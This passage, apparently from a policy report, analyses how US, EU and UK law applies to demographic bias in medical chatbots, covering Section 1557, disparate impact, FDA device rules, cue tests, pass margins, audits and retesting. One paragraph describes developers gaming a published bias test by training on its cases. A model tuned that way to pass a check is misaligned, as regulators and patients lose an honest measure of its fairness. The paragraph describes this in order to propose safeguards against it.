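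Most of the rule remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would stop enforcing those parts but would enforce the rest, and the notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions are unaffected. It is uncertain how actively the department will enforce them. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned its members that changed priorities, a reorganization and the removal of online compliance resources had made the department's intentions less clear.

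Labels for housing and gender identity produced some of the largest effects in the tests of language models, and the rule is weakest for these traits. Housing and income are not protected traits under Section 1557, and HHS no longer enforces the gender-identity provisions.

### Different treatment and unequal results

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a trait such as race) and disparate impact (applying one rule to everyone when it harms one group more). A cue test changes only the patient's identity, so it mainly provides evidence of disparate treatment.

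A cue test can easily miss disparate impact. The HHS letter gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin. Some overestimate it in patients of colour, which can delay their care. An oximeter has no setting for race, so changing the race in the patient's record would not change the reading. Researchers can find the error only by comparing readings with the true oxygen levels of real patients.

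A chatbot could fail in the same way. Suppose it is right for 90% of messages in formal English and 80% of messages in informal English, whatever race the patient states. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B write informally, it will be right for 84% of group A and 88% of group B. A test that changes only the stated race would find no gap, but group A would still get worse advice. A test that changes the dialect would detect the problem, but estimating how many patients are affected would also require data on how people write.

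The federal government has largely stopped enforcing rules against disparate impact by race. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and for decades the regulations under it also covered unintended effects. The Department of Justice (2025) amended its Title VI regulations in December 2025 to follow a presidential order against disparate-impact liability. HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations in July 2026, effective immediately.

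HHS argues that the old provisions went beyond the law passed by Congress and encouraged hospitals and others to make decisions by race to improve their statistics. When the Justice Department changed its rules, NHeLP, a health law advocacy group, argued instead that the provisions let communities challenge harmful delays and reduced access to care without having to prove intent to discriminate. Even before the change, individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled against such suits in 2001. Now that the agencies no longer enforce these provisions, people with such claims have effectively no recourse under Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

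The change applies only to Title VI and did not amend the rule on decision support tools. HHS will still treat statistical disparities as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. But Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination and its enforcement procedures, so a hospital can't be sure whether an unintended racial gap still breaks the law.

The emphasis on intent is also a problem for cue tests. A chatbot that gives worse advice when a patient is Black treats that patient differently because of race, but perhaps nobody at the hospital or the developer intended it. A test can't show intent, but it can show that a hospital knew about the gap, and a hospital that sees the result and changes nothing will struggle to call the gap an accident. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a hospital not to test. The HHS letter gives hospitals a reason to test anyway,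 since having no evaluation process would count against them, but the strength of that reason depends on how willing the department is to enforce the rule.

### When software counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it is a medical device, and does not regulate the hospitals that use it. Software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress exempted software that only supports a healthy lifestyle, along with some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. The second exemption applies only if the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA loosened its guidance on both exemptions in January 2026.

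Neither exemption clearly covers a chatbot that tells a patient whether to go to the emergency department, because the patient is not a health professional and the advice is about illness rather than lifestyle. But the definition of a device depends on the maker's intention, and when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI* reports that experts at a meeting on mental health products called for a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products.

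In practice, consumer chatbots have stayed outside medical device regulation. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools multiplied. Section 1557 doesn't fill this gap, because it covers tools that a hospital or another covered entity uses, and no such entity is involved when a person at home asks ChatGPT about chest pain.

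The FDA may be moving towards a fuller set of rules. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It had not previously set out a comprehensive approach to them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper contains 26 questions, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), and the comment period ended on 19 October. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the paper does not change policy or set expectations for companies, and it leaves open whether the FDA's current legal powers would be enough.

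Cue tests would fit several of the paper's ideas. The FDA is considering whether to judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Before release, a company would show the device's competence on benchmarks and then confirm it in clinical use, and monitoring after release would depend on the risk (AuntMinnie, *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*). A cue test could be one of the benchmarks. These law firms and news outlets don't mention a required cue test in their descriptions of the paper.

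The paper also discusses a file that the developer of a foundation model, a general model that other companies build on, could use to give the FDA information about the model. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the company selling the device would still have to prove the device safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). This division of responsibility makes sense for cue effects, because a good result for the foundation model can't replace a test of the finished product.

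Some of the proposals may face a legal challenge. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. US states, not the FDA, traditionally license doctors.

### Records software and state laws

In a separate 2024 rule, HHS required makers of certified electronic health records software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how the developer had assessed fairness. This information would help a hospital make its "reasonable efforts". However, the rule requires only disclosure, so a developer that had done no fairness test could comply by saying so. In December 2025, HHS proposed dropping these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation.

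California requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed professional reviewed it. It also forbids health insurers to use discriminatory AI to decide whether care is necessary. Texas bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and its law states that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, with duties for both developers and users of AI in healthcare decisions, but postponed it before it took effect. None of these state laws sets out a cue test with a sample size or a margin.

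### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on the developer. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, which includes most software for diagnosis or treatment. The developer must examine the system's data for biases that could affect health or lead to illegal discrimination, test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and, where appropriate, tell users how well it performs for particular groups. Hospitals must monitor the systems they use. The Act does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

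These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly. Manufacturers must still follow existing EU medical device law, which requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale.

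Companies that provide general-purpose models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025. They must document their models for the companies that build on them, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks. These duties do not specifically require testing whether a model gives rich and poor patients the same medical advice.

In healthcare, the EU also continues to ban indirect racial discrimination, a concept close to disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim. Using the invented chatbot that misreads informal English could therefore be illegal, even if the chatbot passed every test with stated labels.

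In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI with a medical purpose under its general rules for medical devices. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. The agency has run a trial scheme, the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work through the problems of testing new AI products. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. Equality law bans indirect discrimination based on race, sex, disability and several other traits, but not on income or class.

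### A patient who mentions a low income

The limits of these rules are easier to see in an example. Suppose a company builds a chatbot on another company's foundation model and sells it to a US hospital. The chatbot reads patients' messages and recommends how soon they should seek care. Its advice is right for 90% of messages, but for only 85% when the same messages also mention that the patient has a low income.

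No one in the United States is clearly required to find out whether the chatbot's advice changes with a patient's income. Income is not a protected trait, so the hospital's duty under Section 1557 to look for risky inputs does not cover it. If the chatbot were a regulated device, the FDA could ask the seller how well it works for poorer patients, but the agency has no specific requirement for generative AI sellers to show this. The foundation model's developer has no general duty to test another company's product.

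The answer changes if the income cue also signals a protected trait. "I live on disability benefits" reveals not only a low income but a disability. The loss might also be greater for Black patients who mention money than for White patients who do, which would be a difference by race. A hospital that wants to know its legal position should therefore vary both income and race in the same test.

Once the hospital knows about the loss, its ordinary duty to provide competent care matters more than discrimination law. It could ask the seller to fix the chatbot, have a nurse check the advice or stop using the chatbot. If it did nothing and a patient was harmed, the test result would be evidence against it in a negligence case.

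That patient would still have to prove that the advice was below an acceptable standard, that they relied on it, and that better advice would probably have prevented the injury. They would not have to prove that their poverty caused the mistake, and the five-point average would not be enough to prove it. Among 100 patients who mention a low income, the chatbot gives 15 wrong answers, compared with 10 if they had not mentioned it. If disclosure only adds errors, it caused five of the 15, or one-third. But if disclosure also corrected five of the original ten errors, it must have caused ten new ones, or two-thirds of the 15. The same five-point loss is therefore consistent with a probability below or above one-half that disclosure caused a particular patient's wrong answer, and the usual civil standard in US courts is "more likely than not".

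An expert could get better evidence by running the patient's own message many times, with and without the mention of income. If the chatbot answered correctly in 95 of 100 runs without the income cue and in 20 of 100 with it, the cue would almost certainly explain the mistake. This works only if the company has kept the model version the patient used and its settings.

The table compares the duties in several settings. The second row changes the cue from income to race.

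| Setting | Who must look for the loss | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital chatbot, income | Nobody specifically | The hospital, under its ordinary duty of care |
| US hospital chatbot, race | The hospital, through "reasonable efforts" | The hospital, under Section 1557 and its duty of care |
| US consumer chatbot that is not a device | Nobody specifically | The company, mainly if its advertising is misleading |
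| Medical device in the EU | The manufacturer, more explicitly if the high-risk duties take effect | The manufacturer, with monitoring by the hospital |
| Medical device in Great Britain | The manufacturer, through general monitoring | The manufacturer, and the hospital under its duty of care |

Suing may soon be easier in the EU than in the United States. New EU liability rules explicitly cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that anyone was negligent. The patient also will not have to show discrimination, so income matters less in such a claim.

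### Requiring a cue test before release

The main argument for requiring developers to run cue tests is that a developer can test a product once for all its customers. Otherwise, each hospital would have to test each product itself, often without knowing the system prompt or being able to control the settings. The large pain study showed that model fees are trivial. Most of the expense is doctors' time to set reference answers and sort the cases, and a public body could share one set of cases among many developers. A requirement would also remove the legal advantage developers have when they don't know how demographic cues affect their products.

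In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports assessing risk by how independently a device operates and the consequences of its errors. But it warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. That would exempt most consumer chatbots from a testing requirement, even though they may be the products with the least medical supervision.

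A more serious objection is that passing a cue test may mean little unless the test includes several kinds of cue, and each kind adds cost. This makes it hard to justify requiring the test for all medical software. Requiring it is much easier to justify for products that recommend treatment or judge urgency without a clinician checking the answer, because their errors can reach patients directly.

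Developers would also learn to pass the test. If a regulator publishes its cases, a company can train on them until the gap disappears, whether or not the model improves for other patients. Even without trying to game the test, developers may fix the cues on the regulator's list and neglect the others. The regulator could keep most of its cases secret and replace them regularly, but then outsiders couldn't check whether the reference answers are right or whether too many cases ended up in the "disputed" category. Publishing each set after it retires would let them check later.

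### Retests after a change

Companies can update a chatbot every few weeks, and an update meant to make it friendlier could also change its medical advice. That is a good reason to require retesting, but a full retest after every update would be slow and would produce false alarms. Over 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance threshold, an unbiased product would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

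A regulator could instead require a short test after every update and a full test when the short one shows a possible problem or when the underlying model changes. Each test should compare the updated system with a fixed standard rather than with the previous version. If a company only had to show that each update widened the gap by no more than one point, five updates could widen it by five points without breaking the rule.

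This approach depends on knowing when a product has changed. Gorijavolu and colleagues propose that companies publish a log of changes to the model, safety filters and personalization, since any of these can affect health advice.

### Pass marks, intervals and the margin

A pass mark is simple for hospitals to use and regulators to enforce, but a bad one rewards poor testing. Suppose a product passes if the test finds no statistically significant gap. In the hospital example, the confidence interval for the racial gap ran from 1.0 to 5.0 points. With 100 cases instead of 800 and the same rates, the interval would run from about −2.6 to 8.6, so the same chatbot that failed the larger test would pass the smaller one.

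Publishing the interval avoids this, because anyone can see that the smaller test is compatible with a gap of more than eight points. It also lets a hospital with many patients from one group apply a stricter standard than its neighbours. The objection is that most patients and many hospital managers will not know what to do with an interval, and a company could publish a poor one and carry on selling, so someone still has to decide when a gap is too large.

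The best solution is for a regulator to set an equivalence margin, require the whole interval to lie within it, and publish the interval whatever the result. A company would then have a reason to run a larger test, because a small one would almost never produce an interval narrow enough to pass.

Setting the margin is partly a medical judgement and partly a question of values. If a product handles 100,000 emergencies a year in Black patients, a gap of 3 points means it misses 3,000 more than if it served them as well as White patients. A margin of 1 point would limit the extra missed cases to 1,000. But with the disagreement rate used in the hospital example, it would raise the number of emergency cases needed for the test from about 760 to about 6,800. A developer has an interest in a wide margin, so it should not choose the figure alone. Doctors can say how dangerous a missed case is, but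 patients from the affected groups should have a say in how large a difference is tolerable.

Separate margins for missed emergencies and unnecessary visits would be more useful than a single margin for accuracy, which would treat a missed heart attack and an unnecessary hospital visit alike. The margin for missed emergencies would be stricter.

### Outside auditors and real patients

A company that writes, runs and reports its own test has too many chances to make the result look good. Gorijavolu and colleagues point to HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI designed and used to evaluate its own models. They compare outside researchers to the people who looked for software security flaws before companies agreed not to sue them.

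They propose a "safe harbor" for approved researchers, who could test the product at scale as ordinary users see it. Limits on the rate of questions, logs of the researchers' activity and privacy protections would address some of the companies' concerns. Researchers would report problems responsibly. A company might reasonably fear headlines based on an artificial test, like those about ChatGPT Health. Letting the company comment on a draft would reduce that risk, but it should not be able to block publication.

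Even a good audit can only find effects that its test cases contain. Monitoring real patients can reveal disparate impact, for example when a chatbot works badly for people who describe pain in an unusual way. The FDA can already require follow-up studies of certain devices on the market, and Gorijavolu and colleagues want similar monitoring for chatbots that advise patients. The HHS letter also lists auditing tools while they are in use as one way a hospital could reduce the risk of discrimination.

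Measuring whether a chatbot's advice leads to worse outcomes for some groups is much harder than running a cue test. The company usually doesn't know whether a user went to hospital or what the doctor found there, and linking conversations to medical records raises privacy problems. It may not know the user's race or income either, and inferring them creates a new risk of misuse. Even with perfect data, something other than the advice might explain a gap in outcomes, a difficulty shared by researchers who study doctors through patient records.

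Hospitals are better placed to start, because they already hold the records. A cue test is often better than monitoring at explaining a problem, though worse at finding one. If a hospital found that its chatbot missed more emergencies among Black patients, it could change the racial cue in those patients' messages and run them again. If the gap disappeared, that would point to the model's reaction to race; otherwise, the hospital would have reason to look at wording, symptoms or its own procedures.

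### Clinicians' level or a stricter one

Regulators also have to decide whether a model should match clinicians or do better. The case for comparing it with clinicians is that patients need care from someone. Suppose a hospital's staff and its chatbot miss these shares of emergencies (the numbers are invented):

| | White patients | Black patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
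| Chatbot | 10% | 13% | 3 points |

The chatbot misses fewer emergencies than the staff do in both groups, but its gap between the groups is larger. If a regulator banned it because of that gap, the share of emergencies missed in Black patients would rise from 13% to 22%. A rule that a chatbot's gap be no larger than the clinicians' would have this effect, so requiring chatbots to match clinicians is not always lenient.

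There are still good reasons to expect more of a model than of doctors. A patient who gets poor advice from a biased doctor may see a different doctor next time, but everyone who uses a chatbot gets the same bias. A company can also correct a model and check the correction on thousands of cases within days, which nobody can do with the medical profession. Section 1557's ban on discrimination also has no exception for a tool that discriminates less than doctors do.

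The human benchmark also has a practical weakness. Experiments haven't established how large the gap is among clinicians, so a company could choose whichever study found the largest one. A clinician also may not be the right comparison for a consumer chatbot, whose users might otherwise search the web or get no advice at all.

A regulator could require a product to serve every group at least as well as the care it replaces. Where identity is medically irrelevant, the regulator could also require the gap in care between groups to stay within a fixed margin, even if the gap under clinicians is wider. A chatbot like the one in the table would meet the first condition but perhaps not the second. If it failed the second, the regulator could still allow its use for a limited time, provided the gap was published and corrected by a deadline, since withdrawing the chatbot would harm the patients the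 margin is supposed to protect.
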